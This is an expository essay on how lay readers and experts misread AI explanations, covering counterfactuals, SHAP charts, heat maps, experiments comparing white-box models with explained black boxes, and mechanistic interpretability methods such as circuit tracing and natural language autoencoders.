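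The smallest change that would reverse a decision also may not involve the feature that contributed most to it. Consider a third applicant, who earns $60,000 and has missed two payments. Her log-odds are −0.8. Compared with the average applicant, her income contributed +0.5 and her missed payments −1.35. By the first of these measures, the nearest counterfactual is an income of $76,000, so her letter would mention only her income, which had helped her, and leave out her missed payments.

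That letter would describe a change that is sufficient for approval but not necessary, since one fewer missed payment would also have been enough. According to *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), nearly all existing methods produce sufficient reasons of this sort, but a person who receives only one may well think it is the only way to get approved.

To turn a counterfactual into a plan, a reader also needs knowledge about the world, such as how changing one feature affects another. Barocas and colleagues describe a lender that considers income and length of employment. An applicant told to earn more might find a better-paid job, but this resets their length of employment, so they may still be rejected. Waiting for a raise improves both features, so a smaller increase in income than the lender specified could be enough.

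People can also mistake a counterfactual about the model for a fact about the world. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked 93 people how a friend called Tom could raise his salary. An AI system had predicted that he earned less than £30,000. Some participants also read counterfactuals, such as that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant. They were more willing to recommend the changes than those who saw only the prediction, although they didn't think the features predicted salary any better. In a second experiment, a reminder that AI systems pick up correlations, which need not be causes, weakened the effect.

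### Heat maps

For an image classifier the features are pixels, and software usually displays the attribution as a heat map, a coloured overlay that marks the areas with the most influence on the output. Heat maps are the easiest of these explanations to take in at a glance, but they show only where in the image the useful information was, not what it was. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) gives the example of a network that identifies birds. Its heat maps usually highlight the head or upper body whatever the species, and a reader can only guess whether the colour, texture or shape mattered. The problem is easier to spot in a classifier that recognises wolves by the snow behind them, because a highlighted background is enough to raise suspicion.

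Experiments suggest that people learn little from heat maps beyond location. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people used them to judge whether a network had relied more on a picture or on its caption. They judged correctly 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 50. The experiment used two kinds of map, and whenever one kind led people to the right answer, the other did not. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues found that maps helped people notice some of the image features to which a network was sensitive, but were of very limited help in predicting its output for new images.

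Some heat maps have a fault that readers can't detect by studying the map, however carefully. Sarpong and Commey describe a check in which researchers replace a trained network's weights with random numbers. The maps should then change a great deal, but those from a method called guided backpropagation did not. If a map stays much the same after the network has lost everything it learned, it can't be explaining what the network learned. To rely on a map safely, a reader would have to know which method produced it and whether that method passed the check.

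### Nine readers and three explanations

In interviews, Xuan and colleagues showed several of these explanations to nine lay readers, all of whom had applied for a credit card before. A small neural network had given Alex a score of 31 out of 100, and he needed 50 for a higher credit limit. The participants saw a SHAP attribution, a counterfactual and a set of ICE curves, one at a time, and answered the same four questions about each, using only that explanation.

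None of the three explanations gives enough information to answer all four questions. The table shows how many people relied on an unsupported assumption to get an answer.

| Question | SHAP attribution | Counterfactual | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which three features had the biggest impact? | Answerable | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Did a feature's current value help or hurt? | Answerable | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
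| Would raising a feature raise or lower the score? | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 | Answerable |
| What could Alex change to score 50? | 3 of 9 | Answerable | Answerable |

Participants were generally right about what an explanation showed, but made mistakes when they tried to infer other things from it. Seven assumed that the features in the smallest set of changes must be the most important. Four assumed that the direction of a change revealed the feature's effect, so anything Alex had to increase must have been lowering his score. The loan applicant on $60,000 is a counterexample to both assumptions.

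With the ICE curves, all nine ranked the features by slope or shape, and six thought the curve's position at Alex's current value showed how much the feature had contributed. All nine also expected Alex's curves to hold for other applicants.

The participants also all assumed that the effects of several changes on ICE curves could be added together, which Xuan and colleagues did not question. This assumption can be wrong even for the loan formula if the curves show probabilities. Raising the first applicant's income to $118,000 adds 66 percentage points to her 29 per cent chance of approval, and removing the missed payment adds 21. Adding both would give her a 116 per cent chance, but the formula gives 98. A reader can still use the curves to answer the question about reaching 50 per cent if a single change is enough.

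Xuan and colleagues then put all three explanations on one dashboard. It contained a valid answer to every question but didn't reliably correct the errors. Participants tended to choose the explanation they found most intuitive and use it for everything. One had ranked the features by their ICE curves, saw that the attribution seemed to agree, and took this as proof that this method worked. Another couldn't make sense of the increases and decreases in the attribution and went back to the curves. A chatbot that fetched the right explanation for each question also often left the original misreading in place, so Xuan and colleagues designed the version they later tested in their experiment with 316 people.

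Nine people are too few to show how common each mistake is. The interviews are better evidence of how the mistakes arise, because participants explained their reasoning aloud and several independently invented the same rules.

### What makes an explanation leaky

"Leaky" explanations are named after a programming problem. Software can let a programmer open a file on a distant computer as if it were on her own, and she needn't think about the network until the connection fails. Then she can't make sense of the error without knowing the details that the software hid.

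Overconfidence is therefore only part of the reason people misread explanations. The explanations also leave out the facts that would show them the mistake. This is consistent with what happened with the dashboard, where participants had the right chart on the screen but no reason to stop using the wrong one.

Even a reader who knows the hidden details can't always tell from an attribution which way each feature should move. They can work it out for the linear loan formula, but for Alex's neural network they can conclude only that the attribution doesn't determine the answer.

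### The illusion of explanatory depth

Explanations that seem easy may make this worse. In their earlier experiment with 200 people, Xuan and colleagues found that participants were best at reading feature-importance charts and pictures of the model's decisions, but were also especially likely to over-interpret them.

In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described a related error, the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Other researchers have since found it for everyday things such as bicycles. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues looked for it among readers of SHAP values. They studied 40 people in supervised video calls and another 107 online without supervision. Most participants had little or no practical knowledge of AI.

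Every participant saw a table of 16 loan requests with the predicted risk of default for each. Colours showed how far each feature had moved the prediction above or below a reference of 32 per cent, and participants could call up more requests or invent their own. They rated their understanding of the model on a seven-point scale, then rated it again after writing down how they thought the model worked, after answering eight questions about its predictions, and after seeing their results.

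In the online group, the average rating rose from 4.33 before people saw the SHAP values to 4.75 afterwards, then fell to 3.64 once they had seen their results. Between seeing the SHAP values and seeing their results, 72 per cent of this group and 63 per cent of the supervised group lowered their ratings. The online group answered an average of 2.66 of the eight questions correctly and the supervised group 2.85, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing.

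Answering the questions didn't lower the ratings in either group. Writing an explanation lowered them only in the supervised group, where people spent longer on it. The online participants apparently didn't notice how little they knew until they saw their marks. Some of the final drop may be a reaction to a poor result, and the test was hard because people had to work out a whole model from explanations of single cases. But nearly everyone who sees several local explanations will try to generalise from them, as all nine of Xuan and colleagues' participants did.

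Dinu, Bigham and Kolter also found a modest benefit from SHAP in an earlier experiment (*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, 2020). They showed 796 people pairs of models that predicted Airbnb prices and asked which would be more accurate in practice. People given SHAP attributions chose correctly 61.6 per cent of the time, compared with 54.8 per cent for people given random numbers in the same format. With one version of the data, people given random numbers chose correctly 60.2 per cent of the time, perhaps because they ignored the explanation and picked the model with the smaller displayed error.

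Six of the supervised participants in Chromik and colleagues' study thought aloud as they worked. They noticed that features interacted, but often misjudged how much. Some assumed that a feature such as the number of dependants would always push the risk in one direction, and when they found cases that didn't fit, they decided the AI was illogical.

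## Experiments comparing white-box models with explained black boxes

Experiments give mixed evidence on whether people without training understand white-box models better than black boxes with post-hoc explanations, as they should if white-box models solved the problem. The results are mixed partly because researchers have tested different kinds of understanding. Some asked people to predict a model's output or name its most important feature. Others tested whether people caught the model's mistakes or could say what its charts meant.

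### Predicting the model's output

In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) surveyed 336 people in the United States, half of whom worked in schools and half in property rental and leasing. The school workers saw models that predicted whether a student would fail the final year of high school, and the property workers saw models that predicted whether a house would sell for at least $645,000. Each person saw, in random order, a white-box model (either a decision tree or a linear formula) and a random forest. The random forest came with SHAP charts for some people but not others.

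For each model, participants read the profile of one student or house and predicted how the model would classify it. Bell and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between white-box and black-box models in either survey.

This evidence is weaker than it may seem. Each person made only one prediction for each model, so the surveys could have missed a modest difference. The averages also combine models that gave different results. In the housing survey, people predicted significantly better with the tree than with either the linear formula or the random forest without SHAP. They did best with the forest and SHAP, though not significantly better than with the tree. In the education survey, people did best with the forest without SHAP, but again not significantly better than with the tree.

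School workers did best with the model they knew least about, but nobody in these surveys saw a black box without any explanation. Bell and colleagues first gave everyone an overview of how important each feature was to their model as a whole. A school worker who knows that the first-year grade matters most, and sees that a student's was poor, can make a good guess without a diagram or a formula. People who saw a tree or a formula also had this overview, so the surveys mainly measured how much the diagram or formula added to it.

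Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, found a clearer benefit from seeing the model, but only when it was very small. By 2021 they had run four experiments, in which a total of 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear formula. In the first experiment, they randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Four groups had a formula with either two or eight features, with its coefficients either shown or hidden. The fifth had no formula. For ordinary apartments both formulas gave the same rounded prices, so any difference between the four groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

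The two-feature formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. People who saw this formula were the best at guessing the model's prices. Those who saw all eight coefficients did worst of the four groups, worse even than people who saw no coefficients. Both results held in a second experiment with 750 people and prices a tenth as high. The researchers had predicted the first result but found the second in a later analysis of the data.

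One coefficient in the larger formula may have caused particular trouble. It lowered the price for each additional room, to account for the correlation between total rooms and bedrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people may have taken this for a mistake.

The hidden formulas came with no explanation, so these experiments can't show how a black box with SHAP would have compared. But they show that seeing a model's whole calculation can make people worse at predicting its output.

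### Naming the most important feature

Bell and colleagues also showed participants a profile with the model's output and asked which feature was most important to the model overall. In the education survey, the correct answer was the student's first-year grade. Average accuracy again did not differ significantly between white-box and black-box models, but within the white-box group it differed between the linear formula and the tree.

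| Model | People who named the first-year grade |
|---|---|
| Random forest with SHAP | 87 of 91 (96%) |
| Linear formula | 72 of 77 (94%) |
| Random forest without SHAP | 60 of 69 (87%) |
| Decision tree | 65 of 83 (78%) |

The tree caused more disagreement in the housing survey. Of the 84 people who saw the linear formula, 71 chose the house's grade. Of the 76 who saw the tree, 30 chose living area, 24 chose size above ground and 20 chose grade. According to Bell and colleagues, people tended to choose the feature at the top of the tree or one at the end of a branch, even though the overview showed which features mattered most.

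Bell and colleagues acknowledge that the question was ambiguous. Participants were looking at one student or house, and some named the feature that mattered most in that case instead of the one that mattered most overall. The researchers therefore think the scores understate how well participants understood the models. The ambiguity may also have favoured SHAP, because the top feature in the SHAP chart for a single case was almost always the top feature overall. Someone who misunderstood the question would usually still have answered correctly with a SHAP chart, but could easily have answered wrongly by tracing one student's path through a tree.

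Both groups of workers rated the white-box models as more confusing, and the property workers also felt they understood them less well. These differences appear in Bell and colleagues' statistics, although they write in their discussion that the two classes of model did not differ on any of the four measures.

Ratings of this kind are a poor guide to understanding, but in the education survey they were somewhat related to performance. People who said they were confused were worse at predicting the model's output, except when they had seen the random forest without SHAP. Bell and colleagues conclude that too much information had confused these people. This is tentative because only 14 to 41 people per model said they were confused, and some may have described the model as confusing because they found the task hard for other reasons.

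### Catching the model's mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested one of the main arguments for white-box models, that people can spot their faults. They used an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised its estimate by $700,000, far more than a buyer would probably pay for them. In the first and second experiments, people who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not, even though the coefficients should have made the fault easier to notice.

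In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates for every apartment before they learned that there was a model, and seeing its coefficients no longer affected how well they corrected the mistake. The researchers suspected that the numbers had been distracting people from the apartment itself. They tested this in a fourth experiment, in which some of the 800 participants saw a message in red that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the coefficients did worse again when there was no message, but there was no significant difference when the message was shown.

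The people who saw the two-feature formula understood it well enough to predict its prices, but they didn't question whether those prices made sense. Understanding the formula also didn't make them follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, where its estimates were more accurate than their own.

Training in machine learning doesn't remove the difficulty. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000. Six used a GAM, and five used SHAP with a black box made of many decision trees. The researchers had planted four faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age, as a careless analyst might when filling in missing values. This made the predictions jump at 38.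 They also asked two questions to test whether participants recognised the limits of the data.

| Problem | Data scientists who noticed it |
|---|---|
| A model trained on 1994 data might not work today | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty wrongly classified cases are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
| Predictions jump at age 38 because of false data | 4 of 11 |
| Two features both record education, which divides its importance between them | 3 of 11 |
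| Working hours are grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| The same type of employer appears under several names | 1 of 11 |

Participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems. They did worse on the four faults in the data, noticing them in only 11 of 44 opportunities, even though Kaur and colleagues counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing. Yet their average confidence that they understood the charts was 5.6 out of 7. One GAM user saw the jump at 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The chart showed the model accurately, and this person read the height of the curve correctly but mistook the result of a data error for a fact about income.

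Eleven people are too few to show whether the GAM or SHAP was better for finding faults. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues later ran a controlled experiment with 119 practitioners, some of whom had no interpretability tool (*Interpretability Gone Bad*, 2024). Those who had static charts from a GAM or SHAP spent about a fifth as long on the task as those without a tool, and their answers about the data and model were 17 per cent less accurate. Interactive tools didn't help and took more mental effort to use. The researchers think people stop looking once a chart suggests a plausible answer. The figures for static charts combine the GAM and SHAP, so they can't show whether one did more harm.

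### Reading the charts and knowing their limits

The best experimental result for white-box models comes from a survey that Kaur, Nori and their colleagues ran after watching the 11 data scientists. In the survey, 197 people with machine learning experience saw the charts from either the GAM or SHAP and answered four multiple-choice questions about them, such as which feature was the third most important. GAM users answered more accurately, felt more confident that they understood the charts and reported less mental effort.

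For about half the participants, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. Among these participants, GAM users were less confident than SHAP users that the model was reasonable. But the nonsensical charts did not make GAM or SHAP users less willing to deploy the model.

A weakness of the comparison is that the charts came from different software and explained different models. Kaur and colleagues would have preferred to apply SHAP to the GAM itself, but that would have taken too much computing power. The two models were almost equally accurate, but the GAM's advantage could partly reflect a clearer chart design.

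Hardly anyone in either group could explain the scores on the charts. The researchers asked participants to describe the axes, one of which showed a score for each feature's contribution. Only 5.6 per cent accurately described this axis on charts that explained a single prediction, and 1.9 per cent on charts that showed the effect of one feature. About half didn't understand the scores, and often took them for the model's predictions. Many others just repeated the axis title, perhaps because they didn't want to write a longer answer in a survey that took 44 minutes on average. More participants may therefore have understood the scores, but these were people who worked with such models and had a tutorial available.

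Some white-box models may also encourage people to draw conclusions that go beyond the explanation. Xuan and colleagues gave 200 mostly lay readers explanations of either a logistic formula (101 people) or a decision tree (99 people). Both groups understood what the explanations showed about equally well. But the logistic formula group was better at recognising when they could not answer a question from the explanation, with odds of a correct answer about 1.4 times those of the decision tree group.

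Xuan and colleagues suggest that people over-interpret models that look easy. As in the surveys by Bell and colleagues, readers tended to assume that the feature at the top of the tree was the most important. But the difference between the tree and the formula only just reached statistical significance, and it covers all four kinds of explanation in the experiment, not just the tree and formula. The tree also used only three features while the formula used seven, so the smaller number of features, rather than the tree's form, may have made people think they understood the model fully.

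### Why the results differ

Part of the reason is that "white-box model" covers forms with different uses. A formula's weights help people compare features overall, while a tree is easier to follow for a single case. This fits Bell and colleagues' results, where the formula was better than the tree for naming the top feature but worse for predicting a house's price category. These differences partly cancelled out when the researchers averaged the results for the two forms. A GAM replaces a formula's multiplication with heights on a chart, which may be why it did well in the survey of data scientists.

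The subject of the model also matters. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tested 340 people on small neural networks that classified wines by quality or mushrooms by edibility. The researchers explained each network with a simple stand-in, either a decision tree or a set of weights like those in a linear formula. Some people saw both kinds. The stand-ins agreed with the network on 90 per cent of the test cases. They were post-hoc explanations, but they had the same form as white-box models.

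For mushrooms, people predicted the network's answer correctly 78.7 per cent of the time when they could look at the tree and 65.6 per cent when they could look at the weights. For wine, people did better with the weights when they had to work from memory, predicting correctly 72.3 per cent of the time compared with 63.9 per cent with the tree. Participants then tried to change one feature so that the network would reverse its prediction. For wine, they succeeded 43.6 per cent of the time if they had learned the weights and 26.8 per cent if they had learned the tree. For mushrooms, there was no significant difference.

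Bin Rawshan and colleagues say the tree probably succeeded with mushrooms because the mushroom data had more relationships that a straight line can't describe, and because the mushroom tree was slightly smaller than the wine tree. The size of the numbers may also have affected how people used the weights. In a computer simulation of participants' reasoning, rough mental arithmetic gave the right answer for wine 48.1 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing, while judging by the features' influence without doing the sums gave it 73.3 per cent of the time. For mushrooms, where the numbers were smaller, the arithmetic worked better. An experiment with only one dataset could therefore make either form look better.

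The amount of information on the screen is probably another factor, but its effect depends on the task. People estimating apartment prices did clearly worse with eight coefficients than with two. Bin Rawshan and colleagues found no significant difference between explanations with three and six weights, or between trees with two and three levels. Their participants only had to choose between two categories, and a rough idea of the largest weights may be enough for that. To estimate a price in dollars, people need to take every coefficient into account.

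The studies also differed in how much they explained the black boxes. The apartment experiments gave no explanation, the surveys by Bell and colleagues gave at least a ranking of the features, and the experiments with data scientists gave the full set of SHAP charts. A white-box model might do better than a black box with no explanation but not better than one with a feature ranking. The experiment by Xuan and colleagues had no black box, so it can show that people misread white-box models but not whether they misread them less than black boxes.

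Finally, the studies selected their participants differently. Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 300 people who had failed a simple comprehension test on the explanations. Their results therefore describe only the people who passed, roughly half of those who tried, and an ordinary group of loan applicants or patients would probably do worse. The data scientists in the survey had much more relevant experience, which may have helped them read the GAM's charts, but most of them still couldn't explain the scores.

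The experiments leave little doubt that white-box models share the problem. School workers misread trees, lay readers drew unsupported conclusions from formulas, and data scientists couldn't explain the scores in a GAM. The evidence that white-box models are no easier to understand than explained black boxes is much weaker. It comes mainly from the surveys by Bell and colleagues, which had one question per task and an ambiguous second task. The white-box model did better in the comparison that asked more questions.

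### The reply from defenders of white-box models

A defender of white-box models can accept all these results and still object that the experiments measured the wrong thing. Participants spent minutes with a model, often on a single case, but the main argument for white-box models is about what a person can learn by examining one thoroughly. Like Rudin, *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) and *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) object that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model.

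This matters most when something goes wrong. If someone misreads a formula, a colleague can point to it and correct the mistake. With only a post-hoc explanation, the colleague can't be sure that the explanation itself is right.

Being able to predict a model's output also doesn't show that someone can judge the model. The school workers could often guess the random forest's answer from a list of important features, but they couldn't tell from that list whether the forest treated two similar students differently for a bad reason. Bell and colleagues say people can understand what a black box does without understanding how it works, much as they can use a television. That may be enough for a teacher who wants to anticipate the model's output, but not for an auditor who has to decide whether a school should use the model. Bell and colleagues say they are not recommending black boxes for general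 use.

The apartment experiments contain the best example in favour of white-box models. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues came up with the three-bathroom apartment by reading their model's coefficients, the same ones that distracted the participants. They could see that the model put a high value on each bathroom whatever the rest of the apartment was like, so they knew where it would fail. They write that this weakness would have been harder to find in a black box.

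This reply works only if a capable person examines the model for faults. The data scientists who used a GAM were capable, and their chart showed the false jump at age 38, but at least one of them explained it away. Even when an expert finds a fault, other people need to be told about it in a form they can use. In the fourth apartment experiment, a plain warning about the bedrooms and bathrooms helped people correct the model's price, whether or not they could see the formula.

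## Explanations of what happens inside neural networks

Methods such as SHAP relate a network's inputs to its outputs without following the calculation in between. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to follow that calculation, often in large language models, the networks behind chatbots. Nobody can read these networks as a formula, so researchers break the calculation into parts, name the parts and work out how they affect one another. Every step depends on specialists' judgements, and people outside the field have few ways to check those judgements.

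### How researchers traced one acronym

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, studied how a small language model completes an acronym. They gave it the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it continued with "DAG". They wanted to find the circuit, the set of connected parts inside the model, that produced this answer.

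To explain what happens inside a neural network, researchers start with a record of its activations, which are the numbers computed by units called neurons. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, passes them through a series of layers of neurons, and predicts the next token. The researchers choose which text to run and which predicted token to explain. Outsiders can't tell from one example whether it is typical, and they can't record the activations themselves unless they have access to the model.

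Next, the researchers break the activations down into meaningful components. Single neurons often seem to respond to several unrelated things, so Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network to imitate part of the first. This second network has up to ten million components, but only about 88 are active on an average token. Researchers call these components features, but "internal features" is clearer because they are patterns inside the network rather than inputs such as income.

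When the imitation replaced the original parts, the model's top prediction changed in 50 per cent of test cases. The test left out easy cases and those the original model got wrong. To study a particular text, the researchers add corrections that make the outputs match exactly. But the corrected imitation can still reach the same output through a different calculation, and an outsider who sees only the finished explanation can't tell whether it has.

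The researchers then label each internal feature by looking at the passages that activate it strongly and the tokens it makes more likely. A feature that responds to the word "digital" is easy to name, while features in the middle layers are more abstract and harder to name. Labels can also leave out a lot. In another example, about the sport Michael Jordan plays, the researchers labelled one group of features as representing Jordan and other celebrities, but the group included a feature that responded more strongly to the word "synergy". They included it because it played a relevant part in that sentence, but a reader could not guess this from the label.

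Once they have labels, they draw an attribution graph. Its points, or nodes, are mostly internal features, and its lines, or edges, show how much one node contributes to another:

contribution of *s* to *t* = activation of *s* × weight from *s* to *t*

If a "Digital" feature had an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 towards a "say D" feature, it would contribute 1.5. A feature becomes active if the contributions to it add up to more than a threshold. The arithmetic is the same as in a linear formula, but even a short text can involve millions of edges. Software removes the less influential ones, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain.

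Someone has to decide how much of the graph to remove. Ameisen and colleagues show the trade-off for another acronym. The completeness score in the table measures the share of input to the important nodes that comes from nodes still in the graph rather than from unexplained error.

| Nodes left in the graph | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

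Even the smaller graphs are hard to read, so the researchers combine similar nodes by hand. For example, they merged three features that responded to "digital" in different contexts into one box, because only the initial D mattered for the acronym. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method was good enough. They leave readers to judge whether the groups are sensible, which requires experience with such features. They also chose not to measure how well the final diagrams account for the model's output, because the diagrams often leave out necessary but "boring" parts.

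The last step is to state a conclusion in words. Here, the researchers concluded that features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features for saying that word's first letter, and that these combine to produce "DAG". They tested this by reversing the activations of some groups of features. Reversing either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" group affected the features for saying "DA", as expected from the diagram.

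A lay reader could follow that conclusion but would probably draw others that the diagram doesn't support. The diagram shows the word "National" having almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly through attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens the model draws information from. Their method holds attention fixed and doesn't explain it. A reader who knows this will see the missing line as a limit of the method, but other readers will reasonably conclude that the word didn't matter. The diagram is therefore a leaky explanation, like the SHAP chart that readers took as advice.

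The test results also need careful interpretation. When the model added 36 and 59, reversing the features for the final 6 changed its answer from 95 to 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. If the same pattern held, reversing the features for the final 9 would have produced 92, but it produced 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such patterns.

### Automatic labels and their scores

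Because a model can have millions of neurons or internal features, researchers often use another language model to label them. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable. Automatic labelling has improved since then. Researchers commonly score a label by testing whether a language model that hasn't been shown the neuron's activity can use the label to predict when the neuron will be active.

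In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run experiments on the neurons of an open language model and describe each neuron. A judge model then used the description to predict whether the neuron would be strongly active in a passage, and it was right 95 per cent of the time when the comparison passages were random text. This comparison is fairly easy, because a judge given the description "Colorado" could tell a passage about Denver from one about baking even if the neuron also responded to Utah.

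In a second, harder test, the judge estimated the neuron's activation for each token, and the researchers replaced the real values with these estimates. This undid 73 per cent of the recoverable damage caused by switching the neuron off. The figure applies to strong activations, which the researchers found to be the most important and the easiest to describe.

A neuron's automatic label can correctly describe when the neuron is active and still mislead people about what it does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that pushes a model towards the word "John", both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's label covers only what activates it and doesn't mention John. A specialist who knows how the software made the label can look up the neuron's output separately,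 but other people will probably assume that the label describes what the neuron does.

These scores measure whether a language model can use a label. They don't measure whether a person could use it to draw a correct conclusion about the whole model being explained. The experiments with SHAP charts and decision trees came closer to testing that.

### Descriptions in ordinary sentences

A newer approach trains a language model to describe the activations themselves, instead of using graphs and labels or having a chatbot reword feature attributions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two models. The first turns an activation (here the whole list of numbers at one token) into a few short paragraphs. The second must reconstruct the list from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the first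 model when the reconstruction is accurate.

The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions can be very useful to specialists. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it was processing the question as if the user spoke Russian well before it replied, and even before the word "vodka", the only plausible clue. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

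The descriptions also contain many false statements. Descriptions for a poem about a carrot and a rabbit quoted a line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", that was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for general themes. They trust a specific claim more if it recurs at several nearby tokens, and they look for support from other methods. They also found that the descriptions became less well written during training.

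*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that 64 per cent of the Opus 4.6 system's claims about themes were plausible, meaning true of the text that the model was reading, compared with 28 per cent of claims about named people or things and 24 per cent of claims about details. Researchers can check such claims against the text, but they have no similar way to check a claim about what the model was thinking.

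The same work tested whether accurate reconstruction makes the descriptions true. Before the main training, the first model learns to write descriptions by copying Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking. The experimenters trained one system on ordinary guesses and another on deliberately false ones, both for the small model Qwen2.5-7B. Claude then judged the claims.

| | Ordinary guesses | False guesses |
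|---|---|---|
| Plausible claims before the main training | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after it | 7.6% | 0.7% |
| Final reconstruction score (FVE) | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The two systems reconstructed the activations almost equally well, although one wrote almost nothing true. Both usually quoted the last token correctly, which may be enough for a decent reconstruction. The experiment used a small model and little training data, and the much higher figures for Opus 4.6 suggest that the problem is less severe in larger systems. Still, the result weakens the simple account of the method that Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* gives a wider audience, that an explanation is good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

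Plain sentences may therefore mislead outsiders more than a graph does. People know when they can't read a graph, but anyone can read "the model is planning to end the line with rabbit", and the sentence doesn't show how often such statements are wrong. The researchers had better evidence for this statement than the sentence itself. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the description, changed related words too, and used the second model to turn the difference into a change in the activations. The poem then ended with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

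### The claim that single neurons are understandable

Much of the difficulty in *Circuit Tracing* comes from the second network, which the researchers needed because single neurons seemed too muddled to study. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, argues that this impression is largely mistaken. He estimates that, if one counts positive and negative activations separately, about 90 per cent of neurons in one language model have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related jobs. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on how one counts weak activations and what counts as a single job.

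One of his examples is a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy". During training it came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final list of phrases might think the neuron detected unrelated things, while a researcher who had watched it develop would see the connection.

Other work supports parts of this view. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's calculation can be described with as few active neurons as learned internal features. Shone and Dunlap, as part of an Anthropic programme, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still contribute one concept in one text and a different one in another, so this doesn't mean that 99 per cent of neurons have a single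 meaning.

According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers can explain under 0.01 per cent of what happens inside the most advanced models. Hilton could be right even if most neurons have one main job, since researchers could know what each neuron does without knowing how thousands of them work together.

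The number of parts to explain also grows with the size of the model. Tigges and colleagues could switch off all but the strongest 7.8 per cent of the relevant neurons on each token with little harm to their model's predictions. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same standard of harm to 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. The largest model in the Gemma 3 family needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

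If Cammarata is right, specialists will benefit most, because they could study the network directly without worrying whether a second network had imitated it correctly. Outsiders would also have one fewer thing to take on trust. But someone would still have to label the neurons, decide which connections to leave out and write the conclusion, and outsiders would be no better able to check those decisions.

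### Networks built to have few connections

Researchers can also simplify the network itself by training it so that most of its connections have a weight of exactly zero. Such a network is the closest thing here to a white-box model, because each part affects only a few others and the real calculation may be small enough to draw. This would avoid the trade-off in the acronym graphs, where a diagram with 27 nodes was easier to read than one with 236 but left much more unexplained.

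A smaller circuit would be easier for specialists to check but not necessarily readable to anyone else. A node in such a network is still an unlabelled number until someone works out what it represents. Readers also need to know how attention moves information between tokens, and that a circuit for one task may not explain much of the model's behaviour on another. The experiments with decision trees give little reason to expect lay readers to understand a circuit unaided, since people misread trees with only a few branches and familiar features such as school grades.

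### Tools made for researchers

One could reply that nobody designed these tools for the public. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) address their results to researchers in the field and ask them to treat the results like a colleague's preliminary thoughts at a lab meeting. A tool for finding faults in a model can work even if only the people who fix those faults understand it. In the work on Russian replies, for example, users benefit from the repair whether or not they can understand a description of an activation.

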